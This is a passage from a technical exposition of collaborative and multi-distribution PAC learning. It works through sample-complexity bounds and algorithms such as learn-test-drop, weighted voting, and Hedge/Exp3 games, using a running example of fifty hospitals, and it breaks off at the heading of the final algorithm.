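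The hard instance in that proof divides d scans with random labels among k hospitals, d/k each. This instance cannot give d ln k in general. At the one-distribution rate, learning one hospital's scans with a failure probability of δ/k takes about (d/k + ln(k/δ))/ε records. Learning all k hospitals' scans therefore takes about (d + k ln(k/δ))/ε. The logarithm multiplies k but not d, so this amounts to d log k only when d and k are of similar size. Nguyen and Zakynthinou (2018) recount in *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* that Blum and colleagues had proved a lower bound of order k ln(k/δ)/ε for that case.

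A proof that d log k is necessary would have to use a different kind of class. The upper bound of Haghtalab and colleagues also holds with the Littlestone dimension in place of log|H|. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner when cases arrive one at a time and the learner sees the correct label after each prediction. It is at most 100 for the class of functions that assign the label 1 to at most 100 of 5,000 rare scans, because a learner that predicts 0 for every new scan makes at most 100 mistakes. This class therefore cannot require the extra factor either. By contrast, the class of all cut-offs on a single real-valued measurement has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, so the bound is infinite for this class.

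Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the logarithm disappears for classes of small Littlestone dimension because such classes have stronger guarantees for sample compression. A sample compression scheme keeps a few of the labelled examples, possibly with some extra bits, and uses them to reconstruct a function that fits the entire sample. For rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, four examples are enough. The scheme keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points labelled 1, and the smallest rectangle around them labels all the other points correctly.

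Sally Floyd and Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme of size O(d). Awasthi and colleagues say that a lower bound with the term d log k would be evidence against this conjecture, but they do not claim that such a bound would refute it.

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that every class of VC dimension d has a sample compression scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously. The best previous bound that depended only on d was exponential in d. The conjecture that O(d) examples suffice, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) had listed as an open problem a month earlier, remains open.

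The new theorem does not settle whether d log k samples are necessary, because the suggested link concerns schemes of size O(d). The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues does not settle it either, because its upper bound has logarithmic factors of its own. As of early December 2026, the question still appears to be open, with no published proof in either direction.

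## When one hypothesis fits every distribution

In the realizable case, where some hypothesis h* in H makes no errors at any hospital, learning the fifty hospitals separately takes 100,000 records. Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that needs about 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Learn, test and drop

The learner keeps a list of active hospitals, which at first contains all k of them. It then repeats three steps until the list is empty:

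1. Draw a sample from the uniform mixture of the active hospitals and run ERM on it. The sample is large enough to bring the average error over these hospitals down to ε/4.
2. Draw a fresh sample from each active hospital. The new hypothesis passes at a hospital if it errs on at most 3ε/4 of that sample.
3. Assign the hypothesis to every hospital where it passed, and drop those hospitals from the list.

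ERM always finds a hypothesis that fits the whole training sample, because h* does. With about log(k/δ)/ε records per test, the hypothesis will very likely pass wherever its true error is at most ε/2 and fail wherever that error is above ε. For errors in between, either outcome is harmless.

Each round removes at least half of the list, by Markov's inequality. Suppose n hospitals are active and the hypothesis has an error above ε/2 at j of them. These j hospitals contribute more than (j/n) × ε/2 to the average error. The average is at most ε/4, so j/n must be less than 1/2. In the running example, the average error is at most 1.25%, so at most 24 of the fifty hospitals can have an error above 2.5%. Later rounds leave at most 11, then 5, then 2, then none, so five rounds are enough. In general, about log₂ k rounds are enough.

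The learner pays for training and testing separately. Each round of training takes order d/ε records, however many hospitals are active, so all rounds together take about d log k/ε. The tests cost log(k/δ)/ε per active hospital. Because the list at least halves each time, the total number of tests is at most k + k/2 + k/4 + ..., which is less than 2k. The sum of both costs is of order

(d log k + k log(k/δ)) / ε,

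apart from a factor of log(1/ε) that ERM can add to the d term. Without the logarithms this is (d + k)/ε, or 2,000 records for training and 1,000 for testing in the running example.

The figure of 3,000 makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it is. Training to an error of ε/4 takes four times as many records as training to ε, and the learner does it five times, so training uses up to 20 × d/ε records, compared with 50 × d/ε for separate learning. The advantage is much clearer with 5,000 hospitals, where twelve rounds of training use 48 × d/ε records and separate learning needs 5,000 × d/ε.

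Testing is cheap here because a good hypothesis makes almost no mistakes, which is no longer true under label noise.

### One predictor by majority vote

So far each hospital has received its own hypothesis, which solves the personalised version of the problem. If all hospitals must use the same classifier, or if a patient's record does not show which hospital it came from, the learner has to combine the hypotheses into one predictor.

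Blum and colleagues point out that a majority vote over the hypotheses from the procedure above can fail. For example, if a hospital leaves the list after the first of five rounds, only one network is known to work there. The learner trained the other four without that hospital's records, and they may outvote the first.

A vote does work if a clear majority of the networks are good at every hospital. Suppose there are ten networks, and at each hospital at least six of them have an error of at most ε/6. The vote can be wrong about a patient only if at least five networks are wrong. At most four networks are bad, so at least one good network must be wrong too. If exactly six networks are good, their error rates add up to at most 6 × ε/6 = ε, so the vote is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the patients. The bound is lower if more than six are good.

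In this argument the vote can have six times the error of the networks in it. When OPT = 0, the learner can compensate by training each network to a smaller error, which takes only a constant factor more records. In the agnostic case the factor of six would also apply to OPT, which more data cannot reduce. According to *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, a modified version of Blum and colleagues' algorithm still works if the best hypothesis is slightly imperfect, with an error of ε/100 at every hospital.

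Blum and colleagues' second algorithm keeps every hospital in every round, so that most of its networks are good at each one. It tests each new network at all k hospitals and counts how many networks have failed at each. Before the next round, it groups hospitals with equal counts and takes a full training sample from every group. The next network then fails at no more than an eighth of each group, which keeps failures from concentrating at the same hospitals. For fifty hospitals, the algorithm trains 74 networks, and with high probability fewer than 40% of them fail at any one hospital.

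The learner may need order log² k training samples, each of size d/ε, because there are order log k rounds and there can be as many groups as rounds. The overhead is therefore of order log² k when k is at most of order d, whereas the personalised algorithm has an overhead of order log k.

### Weights in place of groups

In 2018 Chen and colleagues and, independently, Nguyen and Zakynthinou removed the extra logarithm by giving each hospital a weight. In Nguyen and Zakynthinou's first version, every weight starts at 1. In each round the learner draws one training sample from a mixture of the hospitals' distributions in proportion to their weights. It runs ERM on the sample, tests the resulting network at all k hospitals, and doubles the weight of each hospital where the network fails. After 5⌈log₂ k⌉ rounds it returns the majority vote of the networks.

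The training samples are large enough that, by Markov's inequality, the hospitals where a network fails hold at most an eighth of the total weight. Doubling their weights therefore multiplies the total by at most 9/8. The total starts at k, so after t rounds it is at most k(9/8)ᵗ. A hospital where e networks have failed has weight 2ᵉ, which cannot exceed the total:

2ᵉ ≤ k(9/8)ᵗ, and so e ≤ log₂ k + 0.17t.

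For fifty hospitals, t is 30 and e is at most 5.6 + 5.1 = 10.7. So at most ten of the thirty networks fail at any hospital, at least twenty are good there, and the argument for the vote holds.

The learner now draws one training sample per round, whatever the pattern of past failures, which reduces the number of records needed for training to order d log k/ε. The tests are still a problem because no hospital is ever dropped. The learner runs k tests in each of about log k rounds, and each test takes log(k/δ)/ε records. If k is close to d, the overhead is still of order log² k.

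Both papers therefore give a second version with much smaller tests. In that of Chen and colleagues, each test may give the wrong answer with probability 1%, where the first version required every test in every round to be right. Some weights double by mistake and others fail to double when they should. Over many rounds these mistakes are too rare to change which hospitals get attention, and the vote tolerates the few that remain. The total is of order

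(d + k) log(k/δ) / ε,

which gives an overhead of log k when k is at most of order d and δ is constant. Up to constants and log(1/ε) factors, a single shared predictor then costs no more than fifty personalised ones.

The constants in the proof are not practical. The proof uses 2,000 ln(k/δ) rounds, or about 13,800 for fifty hospitals and δ = 0.05. A learner can also use fewer than log k rounds if it draws more records in each.

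Chen and colleagues note that, in the worst case, their algorithms may request on the order of k times as many records from one hospital as from the average one. They leave open whether a learner could spread its requests more evenly without increasing the total.

### When the overhead must be logarithmic

Blum and colleagues also proved that an overhead of order log k is unavoidable when k = d. In their hard instance, a coin toss for each hospital decides whether it has only one common scan or also has a rare scan of its own, which appears with probability 2ε. The rare scans have random labels. A predictor that mislabels a hospital's rare scan has an error of 2ε there, which is too high.

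As with the 60/40 scans, the risk of failure at each hospital has to be about δ/k. A learner needs about ln(k/δ)/ε records from each hospital to see a rare scan with that reliability. Blum and colleagues' bound on the expected total number of records is 3k ln(9k/(10δ))/(20ε), or about 1,020 for k = d = 50 and ε = δ = 0.05.

The proof has to rule out a learner that needs fewer records because it handles all the hospitals together. It places one real hospital at a random position among k − 1 simulated ones and runs the learner on all k. The learner's answers for the simulated hospitals can be checked, because their labels are known, and the procedure starts again if any of them is wrong. The learner cannot distinguish the real hospital from the simulated ones, so the chance that it gets only the real one wrong is about δ/k, and on average it draws only about 1/k of its records from that hospital.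 If it needed fewer than order k ln(k/δ)/ε records in total, it would therefore solve the one-hospital problem with fewer records than that problem requires.

Chen and colleagues stated the logarithmic lower bound for every k that is at most some fixed power of d. The condition matters when there are more hospitals than d, because their construction then gives several hospitals the same distribution and the bound is k ln d/ε. This has the same order as k ln k/ε only if ln k is at most a constant times ln d.

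For k well below d, their claim depended on the d ln k term, and the proof of that term contains the error that Haghtalab and colleagues found. The upper and lower bounds therefore match when k lies between about d and a fixed power of d. In the running example, where k is half of d, the established terms d + k ln k give an overhead of about 3 and the algorithm's (d + k) ln k gives about 6, ignoring constants and δ. Zhang and colleagues call the realizable case settled, which is accurate up to logarithmic factors.

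### The 2018 experiments

Chen and colleagues compared three methods for training decision trees: their own algorithm with weights, Blum and colleagues' algorithm with groups, and pooling equal shares from every source. For each method, they raised the sample budget until the worst error over all sources was at most ε in 90 of 100 runs. They used four public data sets, on telescope signals, white wine, eye states and printed letters. Each had 4,898 to 20,000 records, which they split into 4 to 12 sources.

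The telescope records were arranged into ten sources in three different ways. In the first, records were assigned to sources at random. Pooling needed the fewest samples there because the sources were practically identical, while the adaptive methods had to split their samples among several trees. In the other two, nine sources were copies of one another and the tenth was very different. Pooling did badly in these cases, but the algorithm with weights still worked well.

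Except on the random split, the algorithm with weights almost always needed the fewest samples. The algorithm with groups usually came second, but sometimes needed slightly more samples than pooling. The experiments used tuned constants for both adaptive methods, for example about 10 log k rounds instead of the thousands in the proof. The results support shifting weight towards difficult sources, but they do not test the algorithms exactly as analysed.

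### Several labelling functions

Suppose the fifty hospitals follow three diagnostic guidelines, and the learner does not know which one each hospital follows. The same scan may count as positive under one guideline and negative under another, so no single hypothesis fits every hospital. Deng and Qiao (2024) study this situation in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*. They assume that H contains m hypotheses such that, at each hospital, at least one of them has an error of at most ε. The learner returns one hypothesis per hospital.

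Their method treats the hospital's name as part of the input. Each member of the larger class consists of m hypotheses from H and a rule that assigns each hospital to one of them. Some member of this class has a low error at all hospitals, so a slightly modified version of learn, test and drop applies. The number of samples needed now depends on the VC dimension of the larger class. If H has 2ᵈ members, there are at most 2ᵐᵈ ways to choose the m hypotheses and mᵏ ways to assign the hospitals. The VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so here it is at most md + k log₂ m. Deng and Qiao prove a bound of the same order for every class H of VC dimension d.

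Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs (md + k)/ε records to bring every hospital's error below a constant multiple of ε. In the running example, this is 7,000 records for three guidelines and 3,000 for one. The learner does not have to know m in advance, because it can try increasingly large values. If every hospital has its own guideline, m = k and the advantage over separate learning disappears.

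The computation is harder than the data collection. Deng and Qiao show that, for m of 3 or more, it is NP-hard to decide whether m hypotheses can fit k given data sets. They reduce graph colouring to this problem. Each node of the graph becomes a hospital with its own scan. The hospital labels its own scan 1 and its neighbours' scans 0, so two neighbouring hospitals label the same scans differently and cannot share a hypothesis. The data sets can be fitted with m hypotheses exactly when the graph can be coloured with m colours. This rules out an efficient implementation of their ERM step in general, but other efficient learners might exist.

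The problem has a simple solution if all hospitals have the same distribution of scans and differ only in how they label them. The learner goes through the hospitals one by one, tests the hypotheses it has already found, and trains a new one only if they all fail. A hypothesis that works at one hospital also works, with a slightly larger error, at any other hospital with the same guideline, so the learner trains at most m hypotheses.

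### Dishonest sources

Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, keeps a single labelling function but allows a fraction η of the sources to send arbitrary records and coordinate with one another. The learner must find an accurate hypothesis for each honest source without knowing which sources are honest.

If even one source is dishonest, no learner can guarantee a shared predictor that works for all the honest ones, however much data it has. Suppose all patients at hospitals 1 and 2 have the same scan, which hospital 1 always labels 1 and hospital 2 always labels 0. The other hospitals never see this scan. One of the two is lying, but the records are the same whichever it is, so any shared prediction for the scan may be wrong for the honest hospital.

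If each hospital can have its own hypothesis, the learner can still save data. Qiao's algorithm looks for a single hypothesis that fits the records of at least 90% of the active hospitals. As long as at most 10% of the active hospitals are dishonest, this hypothesis is accurate for at least half of the active hospitals. The learner tests it, removes the hospitals where it passes from the active list, and repeats. Once dishonest hospitals could make up more than 10% of the list, the learner learns a separate hypothesis for each remaining hospital.

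The overhead is of order ηk + log k when k is at most of order d. With five dishonest hospitals out of fifty, the total in the running example rises from about 3,000 records to about 13,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Qiao proves that the ηk term is necessary. In the hard instance, only one honest hospital has informative records, and each dishonest one imitates it with random labels of its own. The learner cannot tell them apart, so it must learn all of them separately to guarantee a low loss on the honest one.

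The search for a consistent group takes exponential time, because the algorithm may have to try every large subset of the hospitals. Qiao links this search to finding a large clique in a graph, where an edge joins two hospitals whose records do not conflict. Finding even a clique much smaller than the largest is NP-hard. He conjectures that when the number of dishonest hospitals grows as a power of k, any algorithm that calls ERM only polynomially many times has an overhead of at least nearly k. If he is right, a learner with limited computing time could do little better than learning from each hospital separately.

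## Learning as a game between a learner and an adversary

The argument behind learn, test and drop fails when labels are noisy. If a network's average error over fifty hospitals is close to zero, its error is close to zero at most of them. But if OPT is 0.40, a network with an average error of 0.40 can have an error of 0.50 at thirty hospitals and 0.25 at the other twenty. Agnostic algorithms therefore run many rounds and rely on the average over all of them being good, rather than on any single round producing a network that works at many hospitals.

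The analysis treats these rounds as a repeated game. In round t, a learner chooses a hypothesis h_t from H and an adversary chooses weights w_t over the k distributions. The payoff is the loss of h_t on the weighted mixture,

L_{w_t}(h_t) = Σ_i w_t(i) L_i(h_t).

The learner tries to make the payoff small and the adversary tries to make it large. The adversary is the part of the algorithm that decides which hospitals to sample next, not a hostile party.

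### Why low regret is enough

The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss that the best fixed hypothesis would have had against the same weights. For the adversary, regret is the total payoff of the best fixed distribution against the same hypotheses, minus the payoff it actually received. If both have an average regret of at most ε per round, a short chain of inequalities, which Awasthi and colleagues use in their proofs, bounds the worst-case loss:

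- By the adversary's regret, max_i (1/T) Σ_t L_i(h_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t L_{w_t}(h_t) + ε.
- By the learner's regret, (1/T) Σ_t L_{w_t}(h_t) ≤ min_{h ∈ H} (1/T) Σ_t L_{w_t}(h) + ε.
- The last minimum is at most OPT, because the best compromise in H has a loss of at most OPT on every distribution and therefore on every mixture.

Now let π be the randomised hypothesis that picks one of h_1, ..., h_T uniformly at random. Its loss on D_i is (1/T) Σ_t L_i(h_t), so the left-hand side of the first inequality is its worst-case loss. Together the three lines give

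max_i L_i(π) ≤ OPT + 2ε.

To be ε-optimal, both players need an average regret of at most ε/2. None of the individual hypotheses has to be ε-optimal.

The second line gives a slightly stronger result than the proof needs. The average of L_{w_t}(h) over the rounds is the loss of h on one fixed mixture, whose weights are the average of w_1, ..., w_T. So the worst-case loss of π is within 2ε of the lowest loss any hypothesis has on that mixture. For a finite class, letting ε go to zero proves the harder half of the minimax theorem without using a separating hyperplane.

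### Hedge

Both players now need a rule that keeps regret low whatever the other one does. Hedge is the standard choice. It keeps a weight for every option and multiplies it by an exponential of that option's payoff. For the adversary, the update is

w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i) exp(η L_i(h_t)) / Z_t,

where η > 0 is the learning rate and Z_t makes the new weights sum to one. The learner's version has a minus sign in the exponent, because it wants small losses.

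The proof that Hedge has low regret resembles the argument for doubling weights in the realizable case. Start every hospital with a weight of 1 and leave out the division by Z_t, so that the total starts at k. Write G_t for the adversary's payoff in round t. For η between 0 and 1 and a loss L between 0 and 1, exp(ηL) is at most 1 + (η + η²)L. The total weight therefore grows in round t by a factor of at most 1 + (η + η²)G_t, which is at most exp((η + η²)G_t). A single hospital's weight, exp(η Σ_t L_i(h_t)), cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

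max_i Σ_t L_i(h_t) − Σ_t G_t ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT.

With η = √(ln k / T), the right-hand side is 2√(T ln k), the bound that Peng quotes for losses between 0 and 1. The average regret is then 2√(ln k / T), which falls to ε after 4 ln k / ε² rounds. For fifty hospitals and ε = 0.05, this is about 6,260 rounds.

A learner that runs Hedge over a finite class H for T rounds has an average regret of at most 2√(ln|H| / T). Because this bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm, squaring that number only doubles the rounds needed to guarantee the same average regret.

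### Three rounds by hand

The three-hypothesis example illustrates Hedge. Hypothesis a has losses of 0.05 and 0.45 on the two distributions, b has 0.30 on both, and c has 0.45 and 0.05. Suppose the losses are known exactly and the adversary starts with the weights of the pooled data, 0.90 and 0.10. To simplify the arithmetic, the learner sees the weights first and chooses the hypothesis with the lowest loss on that mixture, so its regret is never positive. The adversary uses Hedge with η = 3, which is much larger than the proof allows but makes the changes in the weights easy to see.

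| Round | Weight on D_1 | Weight on D_2 | Mixture loss of a, b, c | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09, 0.30, 0.41 | a |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16, 0.30, 0.34 | a |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.27, 0.30, 0.23 | c |

After round 1, the adversary multiplies the weight on D_1 by exp(3 × 0.05) = 1.16 and the weight on D_2 by exp(3 × 0.45) = 3.86. This gives 1.05 and 0.39, which become 0.73 and 0.27 when scaled to sum to one. The learner chooses a again, so the same multiplication moves the weights to 0.45 and 0.55. Under these weights c has the lowest loss, so the learner switches to it. Because c does badly on D_1, the next update moves the weights back to 0.73 and 0.27, and from then on the learner alternates between a and c.

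The weights and hypotheses keep changing, but their averages converge. After three rounds the learner has chosen a twice and c once, and a random choice among the three has a loss of 0.32 on D_2. After five rounds the worst-case loss is 0.29, below the OPT of 0.30. After 101 rounds it is 0.252, close to the 0.25 achieved by choosing between a and c with a fair coin, a combination that no single run of ERM can return.

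### One record for each player

A real learner does not know the losses and has to estimate them from records. The two players need different numbers of records for this. The learner compares all hypotheses on one mixture, and a single record from the mixture is enough for a rough comparison because every network in H can be run on the same scan. The adversary compares all hospitals for one hypothesis, which takes a record from each hospital. Haghtalab and colleagues build their algorithm around this difference.

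If the adversary drew k records in every round, the number of records needed would multiply. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, log|H| is 100 in base 2. Ignoring constants, the learner needs log|H|/ε² = 40,000 rounds. At 51 records per round, that is about 2 million records, which is no better than learning each hospital separately.

Exp3 is a relative of Hedge for bandit problems, where a player sees the payoff of only one option per round. The adversary draws a hospital i_t according to w_t, takes one record from it and observes a cost c_t, which is 1 minus the learner's loss on that record. It then sets

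ĉ_t(i) = c_t / (w_t(i) + γ) for i = i_t, and ĉ_t(i) = 0 for every other hospital,

and runs Hedge on these estimates:

w_{t+1}(i) ∝ w_t(i) exp(−η ĉ_t(i)).

With γ = 0, the estimate is right on average. If a hospital has a weight of 0.02 and the learner is correct on 60% of its patients, the estimate is 50 with probability 0.02 × 0.6 and zero otherwise, which averages 0.6. But a hospital with a very small weight can produce a very large estimate. A positive γ caps every estimate at 1/γ. It also lowers the estimates on average, so the adversary overestimates the learner's loss at hospitals it seldom visits and keeps checking them.

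This version is called Exp3-IX, where IX stands for implicit exploration. An older remedy is to sample at random in some rounds. That remedy biases the sampling distribution to reduce variance, while implicit exploration biases the loss estimates (*Bandits on graphs and structures*, 2026). *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) tested Exp3-IX on ten options over a million rounds, with the best option changing halfway through. Exp3-IX did much better than an earlier variant with explicit exploration and was more robust than plain Exp3. Such changes also occur in the game, where a hospital that is hard in early rounds may become easy once the learner has adapted to it.

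The full algorithm for a finite class starts with uniform weights p_1 over H and w_1 over the hospitals. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw a hospital according to w_t and one record from it. In the learner's weights, multiply the weight of every hypothesis that misclassifies the record by e^(−η), and rescale to get p_{t+1}.
2. Draw another hospital according to w_t and one record from it. The share of p_t held by hypotheses that classify this record correctly is the cost c_t. Update the adversary's weights with Exp3.

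After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of p_1, ..., p_T. To diagnose a patient, the hospital's software picks a round at random and then draws a network, using that round's weights as the probabilities.

The algorithm does not need about 1/ε² records in every round, although a single record gives only a rough estimate of an error rate. Each player fixes its weights before the record arrives, so the error in the estimate is zero on average, whatever happened earlier, and errors from different rounds largely cancel. Over T rounds they add up to order √T, the same order as Hedge's regret with exact losses. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that unbiased and bounded estimates increase the regret bound by only a constant factor, apart from a term for the failure probability. Exp3-IX needs a separate extension because its original analysis assumes that the player observes the exact loss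 of the chosen option. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) provides one for losses measured on a single random example.

The number of rounds follows from the two regret bounds:

- The learner's average regret is of order √(log|H| / T), so it needs about log|H|/ε² rounds.
- The adversary's average regret is of order √(k log(k/δ) / T), so it needs about k log(k/δ)/ε² rounds. The extra factor of k arises because it visits one hospital per round where full information would cover all k.

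The game has to last long enough for the more demanding player, and the sum of the two numbers is always enough. At two records per round, the total is of order

(log|H| + k log(k/δ)) / ε².

In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, this is 60,000 records, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor on k. Drawing the same number of records from each hospital in advance takes order k log|H|/ε², as Zhang and colleagues note, or 2,000,000 records. Exp3 saves data because the learner can take its many rounds without drawing k records in each. It does not reduce the total number of records the adversary needs, since k rounds with one record each use as many as one round with k.

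The bound was a large improvement on earlier agnostic results. Nguyen and Zakynthinou's 2018 method needs on the order of (log|H| + k)/ε⁵ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and only guarantees a worst-case loss of 2·OPT + ε. For the class of all functions on d points, the new bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor when k ≤ d.

The 2022 conference version used a different method for the adversary. It drew one record from every hospital every k rounds and reused these records until the next draw, which also averages two records per round. Another group later found an error in the paper's reduction between partial and full information, and the corrected version uses Exp3 or a similar method. Reusing records needs care in this game because the first use changes the weights, and therefore the hypotheses that the same records are meant to test next.

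### What breaks for infinite classes

Hedge works only if log|H| is finite. Most classes of finite VC dimension are infinite, including the risk scores with 99 measurements, so the learner cannot keep a weight for every hypothesis. Until December 2023, the best known methods avoided this problem in one of two ways, each with a different drawback.

The first is to replace H with a finite cover. A cover is a set H′ of hypotheses such that, for every h in H, some h′ in H′ disagrees with h on the diagnosis of at most a fraction ε of the patients at each hospital. Restricting the learner to H′ raises OPT by at most ε.

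To build a cover, Haghtalab and colleagues draw about d/ε records from each hospital, up to logarithmic factors, and keep one hypothesis for each pattern of labels that the hypotheses assign to all these scans. If two hypotheses disagree on more than a fraction ε of a hospital's patients, a sample of this size almost certainly contains a scan they label differently. The number of records needed grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because, as in the realizable case, a single disagreement is enough to tell two hypotheses apart.

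The cover is small enough for Hedge. With 100,000 scans and d = 100, the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows at most (1,000e)¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2¹¹⁴¹. Its logarithm is d times a factor of about 11, which the running example ignores. The trouble is the data needed to build it. Over all hospitals it takes dk/ε records, which brings the total to

(d + k)/ε² + dk/ε,

or 60,000 + 100,000 = 160,000 in the running example.

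The second term grows more slowly as ε shrinks, so it does not matter at high accuracy. The two terms are equal at ε = 1/d + 1/k, which is 0.03 for d = 100 and k = 50, but only 0.0004 for d = k = 5,000. The cover also requires only scans, not diagnoses. If the hospitals already know how their patients' scans are distributed, they can construct it without drawing any records, and the total is again 60,000 up to logarithms.

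The factor of k remains even when the scans are pooled, because a hypothesis and its stand-in that disagree on an average fraction ε of patients across the hospitals could disagree on a fraction of up to 50ε at a single hospital.

The second way avoids covers and runs ERM in every round, as the learner did in the hand-worked example. Awasthi and colleagues let the adversary play Hedge with one record from each hospital per round, up to constants. With about ln k/ε² rounds, this costs k ln k/ε² in total. The learner draws a fresh sample of about d/ε² records from the current mixture in every round and runs ERM on it. Multiplying the two gives d/ε⁴, so the total is

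d/ε⁴ + k/ε²

up to logarithms. In the running example this is about 16 million, eight times as many as learning each hospital separately.

| Method | Order of the total | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn each hospital separately | dk/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| Cover H at every hospital, then play | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 160,000 |
| Run ERM on fresh records in every round | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 16,020,000 |
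| Target | (d + k)/ε² | 60,000 |

The ERM method beats separate learning only if there are more than about 1/ε² = 400 hospitals, and it beats Hedge on the cover only if there are more than roughly 1/ε³ = 8,000. It does have a computational advantage, because it uses H only through ERM, while Hedge on the cover may have to update 2¹¹⁴¹ weights.

Haghtalab and colleagues attribute the extra samples to the way the errors combine. A learner that plays Hedge can tolerate a very noisy estimate in each round because the noise averages out, but a learner that plays the best response has to get close to the best hypothesis for the mixture in each round. Its total sample size is therefore the sample size for one round times the number of rounds. Peng notes that both factors are tight in the worst case. But with η at about ε/2, the ratio between two hospitals' weights changes by at most 2.5% in a round,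 so consecutive samples come from almost identical mixtures and give the learner nearly the same information.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which shows that the d/ε⁴ term comes from the exact comparison with OPT. If the hospitals accept a worst-case loss of (1 + α)OPT + ε, the learner needs only about d/(αε) records per round and ln k/(αε) rounds, so the d term falls from d/ε⁴ to d/(α²ε²). For any fixed α, the total is of the same order as the target. With OPT = 0.40, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the hospitals would accept an error of 0.49 instead of 0.45.

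### Why the adversary's behaviour matters

The usual analysis of such a game bounds each player's regret separately, against anything the opponent might do. For classes of finite VC dimension, Awasthi and colleagues state a proposition that rules this out as a route to the target. Consider a learner that faces a sequence of distributions D_1, ..., D_T and draws N records in total. Its hypothesis for round t may depend only on records from the distributions up to round t. Then there is a sequence with only k different members on which its average regret is at least of order

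√(dk/N).

To bring this down to ε, the learner needs about dk/ε² records, as many as it would need to learn each hospital separately. With the target of 60,000 records, the expression is 0.29, ignoring constants.

An example with cut-offs shows how such a sequence can arise. Each patient takes one of 100 blood tests, which gives a result between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists of one cut-off per test and predicts the disease when the result is above that test's cut-off. This class has VC dimension 100. The true cut-offs are drawn at random, and 60% of patients with any particular result have the diagnosis that the true cut-offs predict.

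At hospital 1, every result is 1/2. To predict well there, the learner has to find out for each test whether the cut-off is above or below 1/2, which takes about d/ε² records. At hospital 2, each test's result is the midpoint of the half that contains its cut-off, so it is 1/4 for some tests and 3/4 for others. What the learner found out at hospital 1 doesn't help it decide whether the cut-offs are above or below these new values. At hospital 3, each result is the midpoint of the remaining quarter, and so on. If the sequence visits the hospitals in this order, with the same number of rounds at each, the learner has to start afresh fifty times. The true cut-offs are the best hypothesis at every hospital, so the difficulty does not come from disagreement between hospitals.

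The sequence is hard only because hospital 50, the most informative one, comes last. A learner that can choose where to sample can learn all fifty hospitals from about d/ε² records from hospital 50. The results there lie extremely close to the true cut-offs, so they determine which side of the cut-off every result at the other 49 hospitals is on.

An adversary that plays Hedge would not produce this sequence. It gives all hospitals equal weight at first, so records from hospital 50 arrive from the start, and it gradually moves weight towards hospitals where the learner has high loss. A proof that reaches the target has to use such facts about how the weights move, and Zhang and colleagues found one.

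### A separate hypothesis for each hospital

In the personalised setting, Awasthi and colleagues reach the target up to logarithmic factors without analysing the adversary's path. Their algorithm limits what the adversary may do and follows the learn, test and drop pattern.

Suppose n hospitals are still active. The adversary may put a weight of at most 2/n on each, which is 4% when all fifty are active. This cap lets the learner build a cover from one pooled sample instead of a separate sample from each hospital. The learner draws about d/ε records from the uniform mixture of the active hospitals and keeps one hypothesis for each pattern of labels on those records. With high probability, every hypothesis then disagrees with the kept hypothesis that shares its pattern on at most a fraction ε of the uniform mixture. No allowed mixture gives any hospital more than twice its uniform weight,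 so the two disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of any allowed mixture.

The two players then play the game on this cover. By the finite-class bound, about (d + n)/ε² records are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to find a randomised hypothesis whose loss is at most OPT + ε on every allowed mixture. Its loss can still exceed OPT + ε at individual hospitals, but at no more than half of them. If it did so at 26 of the fifty hospitals, the adversary could give those 26 equal weight, about 3.8% each. This mixture respects the cap, but the hypothesis's loss on it would be above OPT + ε, contradicting the guarantee. In the realizable case, Markov's inequality limited the number of hospitals with high loss, but that argument requires an average error near zero.

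The learner next tests the hypothesis on about log(k/δ)/ε² fresh records from each active hospital. Hospitals whose measured loss is at or below the median keep this hypothesis and leave the list. The rest go on to the next round with a new cover and a new cap. Fifty hospitals take at most six rounds. The learner does not need to know OPT to decide which hospitals leave, because at least half of them have a loss of at most OPT + ε, and the losses of the half that test best can exceed that bound only by the test's error.

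Each round pays for d again, while the number of active hospitals at least halves. The total is therefore of order

(d log k + k log(k/δ)) / ε²,

apart from a further logarithmic factor on each term, or 60,000 in the running example without logarithms. Keeping the six rounds in the count would raise the d term from 40,000 to 240,000.

The cap is harmless here because a hospital that leaves the list already has its own hypothesis, so the learner can ignore it in later rounds. A single shared predictor, however, has to work at all fifty hospitals, so the adversary must be free to put nearly all its weight on one of them. A cover built from pooled records may be poor at that hospital. A vote among the six hypotheses can also fail, for the same reason as in the realizable case.

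## Reaching the optimal rate for classes of finite VC dimension

In December 2023, Peng and, independently, Zhang and colleagues reached the target of about (d + k)/ε² samples for a single shared predictor. Their results, published at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2024, showed that a learner can avoid both the dk/ε term and the d/ε⁴ term when H is infinite. This answered the main question that Awasthi and colleagues had posed at COLT in 2023. Zhang and colleagues match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, with a learner that samples on demand and returns a randomised hypothesis. Peng's bound is slightly larger.

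Zhang and colleagues use the same game, in which the adversary plays Hedge and the learner runs ERM on the current mixture. The earlier version of this method needs 16 million records in the running example because it draws a new training sample in every round and discards the old one. The new algorithm keeps every training record and reuses it in later rounds. Most of the proof shows that this reuse is safe and that the data set stays small.

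### The algorithm step by step

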